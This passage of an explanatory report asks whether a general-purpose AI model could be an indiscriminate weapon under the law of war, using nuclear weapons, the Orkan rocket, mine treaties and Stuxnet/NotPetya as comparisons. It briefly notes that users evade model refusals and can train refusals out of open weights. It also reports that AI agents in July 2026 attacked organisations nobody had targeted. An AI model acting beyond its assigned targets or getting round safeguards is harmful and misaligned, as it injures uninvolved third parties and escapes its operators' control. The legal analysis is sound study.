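# Is a General-Purpose AI Model Indiscriminate by Nature?

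## What the law means by a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, is the body of treaties and customary rules that limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its central principle is distinction, which requires fighters to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. To protect this principle, the law restricts how people may use their weapons, so a soldier who fires a rifle into a crowded market breaks the law even though the rifle itself is lawful. The law also forbids a few weapons altogether, such as plague, no matter how carefully they are used. Lawyers call such weapons indiscriminate by nature.

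A single general-purpose AI model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can draft a letter, repair a program, write a thousand fraudulent emails or summarise intelligence reports for an army. Whether something with such a broad range of uses is "indiscriminate" in the legal sense depends on a few lines of treaty text from 1977 and on how strictly one reads them.

### The treaty text and the customary rules

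Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, forbids indiscriminate attacks. Its Article 51(4) defines them under three letters:

- (a) attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective;
- (b) attacks with a method or means of combat that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
- (c) attacks with a method or means of combat whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.

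In each case the attack must also be of a nature to "strike military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without distinction".

Letter (a) concerns the conduct of an attacker who could have aimed at a military target but did not. Letters (b) and (c) cover weapons that even the most careful attacker could not aim or could not contain. The weapons lawyers Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021), in *Weapons Law as It Applies to Nuclear Weapons*, base the ban on indiscriminate weapons on (b) and (c) and leave (a) to the law of targeting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of this body of law, draws the line in much the same place. Its casebook entry *Indiscriminate attacks* classes (a) as attacks that were not directed at a military target and (b) as attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one. Article 51(5) adds two more kinds of indiscriminate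 attack: bombarding several separate targets in a town as if they were one, and striking when the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain. Both are faults of the attack rather than the weapon, since an attacker can commit either with a perfectly accurate one.

All three parts of Article 51(4), though, formally define attacks. Even (b) and (c) apply to a weapon only when it is used in an attack. The separate rule about weapons comes from customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding. The ICRC published a study of these customary rules in 2005. Its Rule 12 repeats the Article 51(4) definition, and its Rule 71, as quoted in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Weapons*, reads, "the use of weapons which are by nature indiscriminate is prohibited."

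Customary law matters here because it binds states that never joined the Protocol, including the United States, and because it covers civil wars. Additional Protocol II, the companion treaty for civil wars, does not define an indiscriminate attack. The drafting conference adopted Article 51 by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it, arguing that the complexity of paragraph 4 would hamper a country defending itself against invasion. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* records no official practice to the contrary since then, and no competing definition.

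The half of the rule about aim has a firmer legal basis than the half about effects. The ICRC commentary derives Rule 71 from letter (b) alone. It concedes that letter (c) rests on a logical argument that "begs the question as to what those limitations are". State practice gives a partial answer, pointing to weapons whose effects nobody can control in time and space. The standard example, which the commentary takes from a US Air Force pamphlet, is a biological weapon. An army can aim one at a barracks quite precisely but can't control where the disease spreads afterwards. A weapon can therefore pass the test on aim and still fail the vaguer test on effects.

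The wording of Rule 71 forbids only the use of weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Bans on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons come mostly from treaties about particular weapons, such as the conventions on biological and chemical arms. The ICRC holds more broadly that existing law already forbids developing certain autonomous weapons as well as using them. On the narrower reading, if an AI model were found to be indiscriminate by nature, the rule would forbid armies to fight with it but would have little bearing on the company that published it.

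Lawyers have disagreed over the line between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful use of a weapon ever since autonomous weapons came under discussion. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, Schmitt (2013) accused the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch of blurring that line. He argued that a weapon is illegal only if it breaks the rules on weapons themselves, so using a lawful weapon unlawfully does not make the weapon illegal. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) goes further and argues that distinction is at its core a rule about uses, which cannot support a blanket ban on any existing or near-future autonomous weapon. Even this argument leaves in place the ban on weapons that nobody can use discriminately, and the disagreement is over how many weapons that ban covers.

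### Whether a model is a weapon at all

Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg define a weapon as an object, device or mechanism that is used, or is intended or designed to be used, to damage objects or injure people in connection with an armed conflict. Use, intention or design alone is enough to meet the definition.

A general-purpose model on a company's server is a very large file of numbers, together with the software that runs it. Its developer designed it to produce text, code or images. Nearly everyone who sends it a request intends something other than injury, and hardly any of those requests are connected with an armed conflict. The model could still count as a weapon because of its actual use, but that depends on how each copy is used. A tractor becomes a weapon when a militia packs it with explosives and drives it at a checkpoint, but this doesn't make tractors in general weapons.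 By the same reasoning, a copy of a model that picks targets aboard an attack drone is part of a weapon, but a copy that helps with homework is not, even if the two files are identical.

A further gap separates a model from an injury. A model produces information, which a person or a machine has to act on before any harm occurs. The gap narrows as developers connect models to tools that carry out their outputs directly, and it closes in a drone that fires on its own.

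The law also has a wider category, "means of warfare", which might cover more than weapons. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg say a nuclear weapon consists of the warhead and whatever flies with it, including fuel, propulsion and guidance. They count the control systems on the ground that the weapon needs in order to work as part of the *means* of nuclear warfare. On this view, a model inside a targeting centre could be part of a means of warfare without being a weapon. That depends largely on whether the weapon needs the model in order to work, and a missile can fly without a model that summarises the reports leading to its launch.

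Official treatments address weapons and decision-support tools separately. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper that first appeared in October 2025, classes as weapons those systems that select and strike targets without further human intervention. It excludes computer tools that only help people decide. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, covers those tools, including language models that armies build into command platforms to query intelligence and propose courses of action. Human Rights Watch warns against treating AI as a singular "weapon", because AI is a family of general-purpose technologies that take effect only through the other systems around them. It still holds that the law of war applies. It argues that an attacker who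 cannot anticipate the effects of a capability cannot limit them either, so an attack with it breaks the rules whether or not civilians die.

It therefore usually makes sense to judge the configured system, meaning the model together with its instructions, safeguards, tools and conditions of use, because armies field that system rather than the model alone.

### How states check a new weapon

States use weapon reviews to judge whether a weapon is lawful before anyone fires it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". A review can therefore end in a ban or in a list of conditions under which the weapon stays lawful.

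The article prescribes no procedure. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg think a proper review is a detailed written assessment of the weapon, the general circumstances in which the state intends to use it, the kinds of target, the expected effects and the area they will cover. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review even if the seller has done one. They infer from the general duty to obey the law of war that states outside the Protocol must also review their weapons, but they admit that too few states do so for the practice to count as custom.

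The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy. In answers to a research institute's questionnaire, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) said that it had no single review body. An authorised lawyer examined each intended purchase, and the army, navy and air force each had their own regulations. The practice dates back at least to the First World War, when the Army's Judge Advocate General approved a new armour-piercing bullet as lawful, though pilots still hesitated to load it because they feared how the Germans would treat them if they were captured. In 2017 the air force also required legal reviews of "cyber capabilities", so software was not exempt.

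Article 36 reviews are poorly suited to general-purpose models. Reviewers start from the circumstances in which a weapon is intended to be used, and a model that can do almost anything has none. Testing is also harder. Human Rights Watch points out that engineers struggle to apply formal proofs of reliability to probabilistic systems, so they rely on simulations and field trials, which only partly show how a system fails. The duty to conduct a review falls on states, so a company that releases a model to the public doesn't have to conduct one, even if armies download the model.

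### Two thresholds for condemning a weapon

If a weapon works well in some places and badly in others, a reviewer who knows exactly how it behaves still cannot tell from the words "cannot be directed" whether it is indiscriminate by nature. The words could mean that the weapon can never be directed, or that it cannot be directed in the places where soldiers will actually use it.

On the lenient reading, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if it has no lawful use. Lawyers usually attribute this reading to the United States, particularly to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual. The Lieber Institute's *2023 Law of War Manual Revision* (2023) carries an announcement in which the department presents the manual as authoritative guidance for its personnel. American reviewers have also used a slightly different test. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Navy reviewers check whether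 a weapon's *intended* use is lawful. This is more demanding than finding one lawful use, because a weapon's only lawful use is unlikely to be the one it was bought for.

The ICRC sets a stricter standard, under which a weapon must be capable of lawful use "in all of the normal or expected circumstances". It applies this standard to autonomous weapons and argues on that basis that a system is indiscriminate by nature if it is so opaque that its user cannot predict its output.

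The readings can lead to different results for the same weapon. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of an autonomous anti-tank weapon that finds armoured vehicles by their signature and sometimes mistakes a heavy construction vehicle for a tank. A commander can use it lawfully in open desert, where there are no construction vehicles. Under the lenient test, that is enough to make the weapon lawful, and anyone who sends it into a town full of building sites is responsible for that attack. Under the ICRC's test, the reviewer has to ask where the army expects to fight. If it expects to fight in towns, and the weapon's mistakes would make attacks there unlawful, the weapon itself fails the test.

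The second "if" matters because a few wrecked excavators do not make every attack in a town illegal. The tanks may be a critical target, a more discriminating weapon may not be available, and the expected harm to civilians may not be excessive. If the reviewer does find the town attacks unlawful, the army can still restrict the weapon, through doctrine and software, to open country. Towns are then no longer among the expected circumstances of use, so the same hardware passes review.

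Both tests have an obvious weakness. Almost every weapon passes the lenient test, because a determined advocate can find a lawful use for even a very crude one. For example, a rocket that lands anywhere within several kilometres of its target could be fired lawfully at warships when the nearest civilian is over the horizon. The strict test depends on which circumstances are considered normal, and an army that wants the weapon will include fewer circumstances than its critics will.

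These weaknesses are more serious for general-purpose models. If one lawful use is enough, a model passes because it can summarise a supply report. That seems too easy, and it arguably misreads the test, because the use that counts should be use *as a weapon*. Poison, for example, does not become a lawful weapon because it also kills rats. If every normal use must be lawful, no reviewer could finish, because nobody can list all the normal uses of a model that millions of people put to new purposes every day. The ICRC's test works much better on a configured system, whose builders have narrowed its uses to a range that a reviewer can examine.

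### Models, safeguards and access

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on enormous quantities of text, and often images and sound. They have it predict what comes next and adjust the weights slightly after each error. This gives the model a broad ability to continue almost any kind of material. A second round of training turns it into a useful assistant that follows instructions. No one writes down a list of the tasks the model may perform, so even its makers discover some of its abilities only after they have built it.

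Developers add safeguards in layers. They build some into the model's weights by rewarding it during training for refusing certain requests, such as help with a nerve agent, until refusal becomes its usual response. Outside the weights, they can place standing instructions before every conversation, run separate filters on users' requests and the model's responses, watch accounts for patterns of abuse, and require proof of identity for riskier functions. None of these safeguards is fully reliable. Users find phrasings that get past refusals, and a filter strict enough to stop every bad request also blocks many harmless ones.

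How much of this still applies depends on how people access the model. With hosted access, the weights stay on machines that the developer or a business partner controls, and the user sends a request over the internet and receives an answer. Whoever runs the service can log the exchange, filter it, close the user's account, or later repair the model for everyone at once.

With open weights, the developer publishes the model file itself. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately, without the outer safeguards unless the new operator rebuilds them. The refusals trained into the weights remain, but a user with modest skill can train them out. The developer cannot see how the copies are used or recall them. The benefits are that researchers can inspect the model, companies can run it without sending their data to a third party, and no supplier can switch it off.

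The same weights can therefore be part of two very different configured systems, so an answer that is true of the hosted version may be false of the downloaded one.

### Two senses of "indiscriminate"

In law, "indiscriminate" describes where a weapon's harm falls. An indiscriminate weapon strikes soldiers and civilians alike because its user cannot confine it to the soldiers. In everyday speech, the word can also describe who is served, as when a shop is indiscriminate about its customers and sells knives to anyone.

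A weapon can be indiscriminate in the everyday sense but not in the legal sense, or the reverse. A good rifle works for any owner and any cause, but it hits what the owner points it at. A weaponised disease that one government keeps under guard for one purpose has a single user, but it kills without distinction. A general-purpose model is plainly indiscriminate in the everyday sense unless somebody restricts it. Whether it is indiscriminate in the legal sense is a separate question, and much of the harm people fear from it is carefully targeted, as when a fraudster has a model write to a particular pensioner using details of her late husband.

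Most safeguards, such as refusals, filters and identity checks, address the everyday sense of "indiscriminate" by restricting who can use a model and for what purposes. They do little to improve how precisely a permitted user can direct it. To make a system discriminate in the legal sense, engineers have to work on its controllability, which is how far a user can predict, direct and limit what it does. A developer can do well on one of these and badly on the other, so the fact that a model will help anyone does not show that it is indiscriminate in the way a cluster of landmines is.

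Three questions keep the two senses apart, and they apply to a rocket, a gas or a chatbot alike.

The test in Article 51(4)(b) is whether a user can aim the weapon at a specific military objective. Outside war there is no military objective, so the test becomes whether the user can direct the tool at the intended person, machine or task, and at nothing else.

Under letter (c), the question is whether anyone can limit the weapon's effects. A disease released against soldiers in a barracks, for example, can spread beyond it. For software, the effects include copying and spreading, and for a published model they include what strangers do with copies that nobody can recall.

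*Does it have lawful normal uses?* This question comes from the dispute over thresholds. The word "normal" excludes far-fetched uses that an advocate might invent to defend a bad weapon. Only lawful uses in fighting count for a weapon, but if nobody designed the thing as a weapon, its civilian uses also count, and their share of its actual use matters.

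## How courts judged nuclear weapons and the Orkan rocket

International judges have seldom had to decide whether a particular weapon is indiscriminate by nature. The two best-known attempts concerned nuclear weapons, whose effects are hard to contain, and the Orkan rocket, which is hard to aim accurately. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, gave its opinion on nuclear weapons in 1996. In 2007 a UN war crimes tribunal convicted a Serb leader who had ordered Orkan rockets fired into Zagreb. Neither court gave a clear ruling that covers every possible use of the weapon it considered.

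### Nuclear weapons before the International Court of Justice

The UN General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces the question to the World Court Project, a campaign by associations of lawyers, doctors and peace activists. The Court answered with an advisory opinion, which carries authority but does not bind states as a judgment would.

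The International Court of Justice (1996) first looked for a specific ban on using nuclear weapons. It found treaties that restrict their testing, possession and deployment, and others that keep them out of whole regions, but no treaty that forbids their use everywhere. It found no customary ban either. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but states disagreed about why. Some said this reflected a shared belief that use would be illegal. Nuclear powers replied that the circumstances that might justify use had not arisen.

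The judges had no doubt that the general law of war applied to nuclear weapons, although states had made most of its rules before such weapons existed. They held that it covers every weapon, including those not yet invented. In paragraph 78 they stated the rule on distinction, that states must "never use weapons that are incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets".

*The human costs and legal consequences of nuclear weapons* (2016) quotes an earlier passage of the opinion, in which the judges found that the destructive power of nuclear weapons "cannot be contained in either space or time". Together, the two statements seem to imply a total ban. Several states argued this, saying that blast, heat and radiation would kill soldiers and civilians alike wherever the bomb fell.

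The Court did not go that far. In paragraph 95, the judges called the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law's requirements, but said they could not conclude "with certainty" that it would break the law in every circumstance. In their formal answer, in paragraph 105(2)E, they found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons "would generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But they could not say definitively whether it would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

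The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried it. The seven opponents did not share a position. According to the voting record of the International Court of Justice, three of them (Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma) had also voted against the finding that no comprehensive ban existed, while the other four had voted for it. All fourteen judges attached opinions or declarations. *A non liquet on nuclear weapons* (1997) called the result disappointing and accused the Court of avoiding the general principles. A court declares a *non liquet* ("it is not clear") when it refuses to decide because the law gives no answer.

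### The small strike in an empty place

Much of the difficulty came from the words "in any circumstance", which meant that opponents of nuclear weapons had to show that every possible use would be illegal. The United Kingdom countered that a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in thinly populated areas, might kill comparatively few civilians.

This argument doesn't show that nuclear weapons are lawful in general, or that any state keeps them for such a purpose, but one compliant use would be enough to defeat the claim that no use could ever comply. In paragraph 94, the judges observed that none of the states supporting the argument had named the precise circumstances that would justify a limited strike, or had addressed whether it would escalate into all-out nuclear war. The judges did not endorse the example, but they could not rule it out either, so they could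 not be certain that every use would be unlawful.

The example of a small strike on warships in an empty sea makes the weapon lawful only under the lenient threshold, where one lawful use is enough. Under the ICRC's stricter test, a reviewer would ask whether the state normally expects to use the weapon in such a place. If the state's plans list airfields beside cities, the warship example is irrelevant.

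The example also shifts the question from nuclear weapons in general to the smallest of them. These weapons vary vastly in power, so a finding about the smallest is weak evidence about a warhead built to destroy a city.

The United States instead told the Court that nuclear weapons can be directed at a military objective, and so "are not inherently indiscriminate". That argument addresses the test on aim but not the test on effects. A missile can land within metres of a bunker and still send fallout over the next town. *The human costs and legal consequences of nuclear weapons* concludes that using them in or near a populated area would be an indiscriminate attack, and that lawyers should presume their use elsewhere to be illegal too. A presumption deals with the small strike better than either absolute position does, because a state claiming an exception would have to prove that it applies.

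Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg judge nuclear weapons one at a time. Their rule forbids the use of "nuclear weapons that are indiscriminate by nature", which allows that some may not be. For each weapon, they want the reviewer to estimate the blast radius, the amount of fallout, where it will spread, how it affects human health, whether anyone can direct or limit these effects, and how long they last. Several of these depend on how the weapon is used as well as how it is built. Fallout, for instance, varies with the height of the explosion and the wind.

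They also record a dispute about whether the rule applies to nuclear weapons at all. Some NATO members joined Additional Protocol I on the understanding that its new rules would not govern nuclear weapons. If the definitions in Article 51(4)(b) and (c) were new in 1977, those states can argue that the ban on indiscriminate weapons does not cover their nuclear weapons. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg find the point legally interesting but of limited consequence, because every state must still refrain from indiscriminate attacks, including nuclear ones.

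### The rockets on Zagreb

The Orkan case concerned a much smaller weapon and an actual attack. On 1 May 1995 the Croatian army launched an offensive against the Republic of Serbian Krajina, a self-proclaimed Serb state on Croatian territory. The next morning Krajina's forces fired Orkan rockets into Zagreb, the Croatian capital, without warning. They fired again at midday on 3 May. The two attacks killed seven people and injured 214. Rockets struck a school, the national theatre and a children's hospital. Milan Martić, Krajina's president, repeatedly told the media that he had given the order.

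The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN had set up to try crimes from the Yugoslav wars, sentenced Milan Martić to 35 years in prison for the rocket attack on Zagreb and other crimes. Its trial judgment, *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2007), describes the M-87 Orkan as an unguided rocket with a maximum range of 50 kilometres. The version fired at Zagreb carried 288 bomblets, each containing 420 pellets. The rocket releases the bomblets 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground, and they explode on impact. Each pellet can kill at up to ten metres. One rocket's bomblets cover about two hectares, roughly the area of three football pitches. At maximum range, the rocket can open about 1,000 metres from the intended point in any direction, and Krajina's forces were firing from between 47 and 51 kilometres away.

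One rocket therefore scatters 288 × 420 = 120,960 pellets. Spread evenly over two hectares, that is about six per square metre, so a person in the open anywhere in the footprint would be in great danger. The weapon is meant to have this effect on an infantry column covering two hectares.

The larger problem is that a gunner firing from 50 kilometres can choose a circle with a radius of 1,000 metres but cannot control where in it the two-hectare footprint of bomblets will fall. The circle covers about 314 hectares, so the footprint fills about 0.6 per cent of it.

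The scatter also shrinks quickly at shorter range, covering less than half as much ground at 40 kilometres as at 49. *Unacceptable Risk* (Brehm 2014), a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, cites an Orkan firing table for 40 kilometres. It gives "probable errors" of 173 metres sideways and 159 metres in range, meaning that half of all rockets land within 173 metres to either side of the aim point, and half land within 159 metres in front of or behind it. Practically every rocket lands within four probable errors in each direction, an ellipse of about 138 hectares. For 49 kilometres, the artillery expert Jožef Poje told the tribunal that the ellipse extends 972 metres from its centre along one axis and 1,032 metres along the other, which makes about 315 hectares.

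Rockets cluster towards the middle of the ellipse, so comparing areas makes the weapon look slightly less accurate than it is. One witness put the Ministry of Defence complex in Zagreb at 300 by 400 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, and Poje's ellipse also represents four probable errors on each side, about one in eight rockets aimed at the centre of the complex would open above it, and the rest would open over the surrounding city. Krajina's army reported firing at the ministry, the presidential palace and the airport on 2 May. The judges found that, of the three, it had hit only the airport, where a single bomblet landed in a car park.

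On appeal, Martić argued that the Orkan was precise even at long range, citing UN military observers who gave its typical error as an ellipse of 180 by 165 metres. The appeal judges of the ICTY (2008) replied that the observers had not explained their numbers, and that even a scatter of that size would hardly make the trial judges' finding unreasonable. The second reply is weaker because an ellipse that small would fit almost entirely inside the ministry complex. But the observers' numbers are close to the probable errors at 40 kilometres, so they may describe the scatter of only the more accurate half of the rockets in each direction. If so, the two sets of figures largely agree.

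### Whether the judges condemned the weapon or the use

The trial judges concluded that the Orkan was incapable of hitting specific targets "by virtue of its characteristics and the firing range in this specific instance". In the next sentence they called it "an indiscriminate weapon", without qualification. Some lawyers have read the ruling as applying to the weapon itself, and others as applying only to its use in that instance.

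On one reading, the tribunal condemned the Orkan itself. The judges referred to the rocket's "nature" and treated the presence of military targets in Zagreb as irrelevant. They relied on permanent features of the rocket, such as its lack of guidance at any range. The appeal judges also dismissed the argument that many armies had used similar weapons.

The other reading is that the trial judges condemned this use of the Orkan. The range from which the rockets were fired was specific to the attacks on two days in May, and the words "in this specific instance" tie the finding to those days. The trial judges also recorded, without criticism, that the rocket's main military purpose is to hit soldiers and armoured vehicles. Poje had testified that it suits large targets outside populated areas. The appeal judges summarised the trial judges' finding as "was used as an indiscriminate weapon", and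 upheld it "in the circumstances of the case". Brehm takes the first phrase as a sign of how hard it is to call a weapon inherently indiscriminate.

The second reading fits the text better, because the judges would have had no reason to mention the range if the rocket's design had been enough to condemn it. But the case also differs from ordinary misuse. A soldier who fires an accurate rifle into a market could have aimed at something else, whereas a Krajina gunner who was trying to hit the ministry and did everything correctly would still have sent most of his rockets into the surrounding streets. Nobody could direct the rocket at that target from that distance. The finding therefore belongs under letter (b), which covers weapons that cannot be directed, as long as "cannot" includes the conditions in which the weapon is fired.

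The same tribunal reached a different result for the Grad rocket. In August 1995 Croatian forces shelled the Krajina capital, Knin, with guns and Grad rocket launchers. Brehm reports that the launchers stood 18 to 20 kilometres away. The trial judges accepted that such launchers are less accurate than howitzers, but did not find their use against Knin inherently indiscriminate. The two cases differed in more than range, because the Grad is a smaller rocket and the judges did not find that the Croatians had used cluster warheads. Still, the tribunal had no general rule against firing unguided rockets into towns.

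For the Orkan, the answers to the report's three questions depend on the setting. Its crew can aim it at an armoured brigade in open country, but not at a building in Zagreb from 50 kilometres. Its immediate effects stay within about two hectares, but the crew cannot be sure where that area will be, and bomblets that fail to explode can kill for months afterwards. It has a lawful normal use against troops and armour, at least for states that have not given up cluster munitions.

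### From the choice of weapon to the intent

The prosecutors had charged Martić with attacking civilians, so they had to prove that he wilfully made civilians the object of the attack. He said that he had aimed at military targets. The judges applied a principle from earlier cases that a court may infer a direct attack on civilians from the indiscriminate character of the weapon. They found that the Orkan could not hit specific targets in Zagreb, and that Martić knew what it would do there but ordered the attack anyway, killing and injuring civilians. From these facts they concluded that he had wilfully attacked the city's population.

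This argument depends mainly on whether Martić knew the rocket's effects. He pleaded that he lacked the military training to judge them, and Poje had conceded that not everyone is familiar with them. The appeal judges pointed to Martić's position as president, his involvement in decisions about weapons, and a UN envoy's report that he had spoken of rocket attacks that would leave 100,000 people dead in Zagreb. Knowledge was even easier to establish for the second day, 3 May, because the press had covered the first attack extensively and anyone involved knew by then how an Orkan affected a city.

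One objection to the inference is that it treats indifference as purpose. A commander who fires a very inaccurate rocket at a ministry may want to hit the ministry and simply not care what else he hits. The objection is weaker because, in an earlier trial over the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal's judges had read "wilfully" to include recklessness. Judges also do not have to draw the inference. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes guidance on proving international crimes, lists the use of an indiscriminate weapon as one of several kinds of evidence of intent. Another is the absence of military objects near the place attacked.

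The judges did not treat the use of the Orkan as proof of every charge. They found that Martić had shelled Zagreb to retaliate against Croatia and to stop further Croatian attacks, and they acquitted him of persecution for the shelling because they saw no proof of an ethnic motive. The appeal judges also held that if an attack is carried out in a criminal way, it makes no legal difference whether it is offensive or defensive. That is in tension with the nuclear weapons opinion, in which the International Court of Justice left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival was at stake.

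### Why states banned mines and cluster munitions by treaty

The Zagreb case took thirteen years from the first rocket to the final appeal, and the ruling depended on the distance from which the rockets were fired. In an early decision in the same proceedings, *The Prosecutor v. Milan Martic* (1996), the ICTY noted that no formal provision forbade cluster bombs. The judges therefore had to apply general rules, and a later commander could always argue that the ruling did not cover him because he had fired from closer range.

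An army that wants to keep landmines can point to a fenced and marked minefield on a guarded border, where civilians rarely go. Like the argument about a small nuclear strike, this one succeeds if a single lawful use is enough to show that a weapon is not indiscriminate by nature.

States ruled out such arguments by treaty. Under the 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, each party promises not to use the banned weapon under any circumstances. The parties also promise not to make, stockpile or transfer it, acts that the general rule on indiscriminate weapons does not clearly cover.

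The definitions mostly depend on how a weapon is built. An anti-personnel mine is defined as a mine designed to explode when a person comes near it or touches it. The cluster convention exempts munitions with fewer than ten bomblets, provided that each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy or deactivate itself. An inspector can check most of these features without knowing where anyone plans to use the weapon. The Orkan rockets that hit Zagreb fall under the cluster munition ban, as Brehm points out, and they would do so whatever the distance to the target.

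The treaties also deal with harm that comes long after an attack. Brehm reports testimony that Croatian police collected about 1,599 bomblets after the shelling, and that several officers were killed or injured doing so. Almost three months later, children found another bomblet and played with it, and the explosion severely injured four of them. These facts played little part in the tribunal's finding that the weapon was indiscriminate. For mines, delayed harm is the whole problem. A soldier chooses which path to mine, but the next person to walk along it sets off the mine, and that may happen long after the soldier has left.

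States have long banned specific weapons. In its nuclear weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice listed several of these bans, from exploding bullets to poison gas, and said that new means of combat had made them necessary without casting doubt on the general principles. States have at various times called many other weapons indiscriminate, including the V-2, the Scud missile, the Katyusha rocket and booby traps, but no general ban covers them all. States use the general rule to condemn weapons, but they have rarely agreed on a list of weapons that violate it.

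A treaty's weakness is that states can leave it. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention took effect in March 2025, the first by any party. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia. Ukraine could not leave as easily, because under the mine ban treaty a withdrawal has no effect while the departing state is at war. In 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the treaty does not provide for.

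The governments that withdrew from the treaty are still bound by the customary ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. If they thought mines fell under that ban, leaving the treaty would have gained them nothing. Their decision makes sense only if they believe that the customary rule, unlike the treaty, allows an army to lay mines in some places.

### What a verdict on a model would have to specify

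Both courts found it easier to judge a weapon under stated conditions than in the abstract. The Zagreb finding covers an unguided rocket with a cluster warhead, fired at a city from the edge of its range. If any one of those conditions had been absent, the judges might have decided differently. To be informative, a finding that an AI model is indiscriminate would likewise have to specify the configured system, the task and the amount of supervision.

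The small-strike argument also applies to AI models, with the same limits. Proof that a model summarises documents harmlessly is no evidence that the same model would be harmless running unattended with access to a power company's network. A disaster on that network would also be no reason to condemn using the model for summaries.

A rocket's range roughly corresponds to how long a model works without anyone checking it. A system that keeps to its task over ten supervised steps may drift from it over a thousand unsupervised ones, because small errors can compound. Judges who followed the reasoning in Martić would want to know how far the system tended to stray over a run of that length, and what its operator had learned from earlier runs. An operator who repeats a deployment after seeing it harm bystanders is in much the same position as Martić on the second day of the rocket attacks.

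The judges in The Hague had the advantage of a firing table, which recorded how far the Orkan missed in tests at fixed distances. Developers test general-purpose models too, but no test covers every task such a model meets. A ban drafted like the mine treaty would face a related difficulty, because nobody can yet determine everything a model will do by examining its weights, whereas an inspector can count the bomblets in a warhead.

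## Malware and AI agents that hit systems nobody aimed at

Where a rocket lands varies with wind, vibration and uneven fuel, and its maker can reduce that variation only so far. Malware is software written to damage or spy on computers, and its programmers decide which machines it will harm. Stuxnet and NotPetya, two of the best-known cyber weapons, differ mainly in that decision. An AI agent is a model that works through a task with software tools, usually over many steps and without a person approving each one. Agents are harder to classify because nobody specifies in advance which machines they will touch. In July 2026, agents running on models from two American companies attacked real organisations that no person had picked as targets.

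### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and journalists later attributed it to the United States and Israel, which never officially admitted it. Its target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the worm had to spread through local networks and on USB sticks, and it spread well beyond the plant. By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 40 per cent of them outside Iran.

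Nothing broke on nearly all of those computers. The damaging part of Stuxnet first checked for certain Siemens industrial controllers connected to particular makes of motor drive running at speeds typical of enrichment centrifuges. Where it found that set-up, it altered the speeds until centrifuges failed. Elsewhere, Stuxnet only copied itself, and it was programmed to stop doing so after a date in June 2012. *Mind the Gap(s)* (2023) calls the damage at Natanz "serious and irreversible". The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges.

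NotPetya had no such check. On 27 June 2017 attackers sent it out through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. It then spread by itself to any machine it could reach on the same network, including machines in other countries. The Danish shipping company Maersk had installed M.E.Doc on a computer in its Odessa office, and within hours the company had lost systems all over the world. NotPetya showed its victims a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the program kept no workable way to restore their files. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack.

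Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. The delivery company FedEx lost about $400 million through its European subsidiary. The drug maker Merck first reported about $870 million and later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. Either Merck figure exceeds the price of many conventional bombing raids. The White House estimated worldwide losses at more than $10 billion. All of these figures are rough because they combine ruined machines, lost sales and the cost of rebuilding.

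The attackers could have aimed NotPetya at particular companies but didn't. The security company ESET found that the back door they had hidden in M.E.Doc collected each company's official registration number, which would have let them choose their victims. One person designs a rocket and another decides where to fire it, but the programmers of self-spreading malware make most of both decisions when they write it, because nobody can steer it after release. The distinction between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful use, which was hard to find in the Zagreb judgment, therefore nearly disappears with such malware.

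A lawyer defending NotPetya could argue, as with a small nuclear strike at sea, that the same code would destroy only military computers if released inside a sealed military network. NotPetya would then not be indiscriminate by nature under the lenient threshold. It still would be under the ICRC's threshold, because its developers built it to spread through tax software.

### The Tallinn Manual and the dispute over data

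Lawyers broadly agree that the law of war covers software. *Twenty years on* (2022) finds "no question" that it regulates cyber operations during armed conflict, just as it regulates the use of any other weapon. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the most detailed attempt to explain how. A group of experts wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. It is not binding and describes itself as "an expression of the opinions" of its experts.

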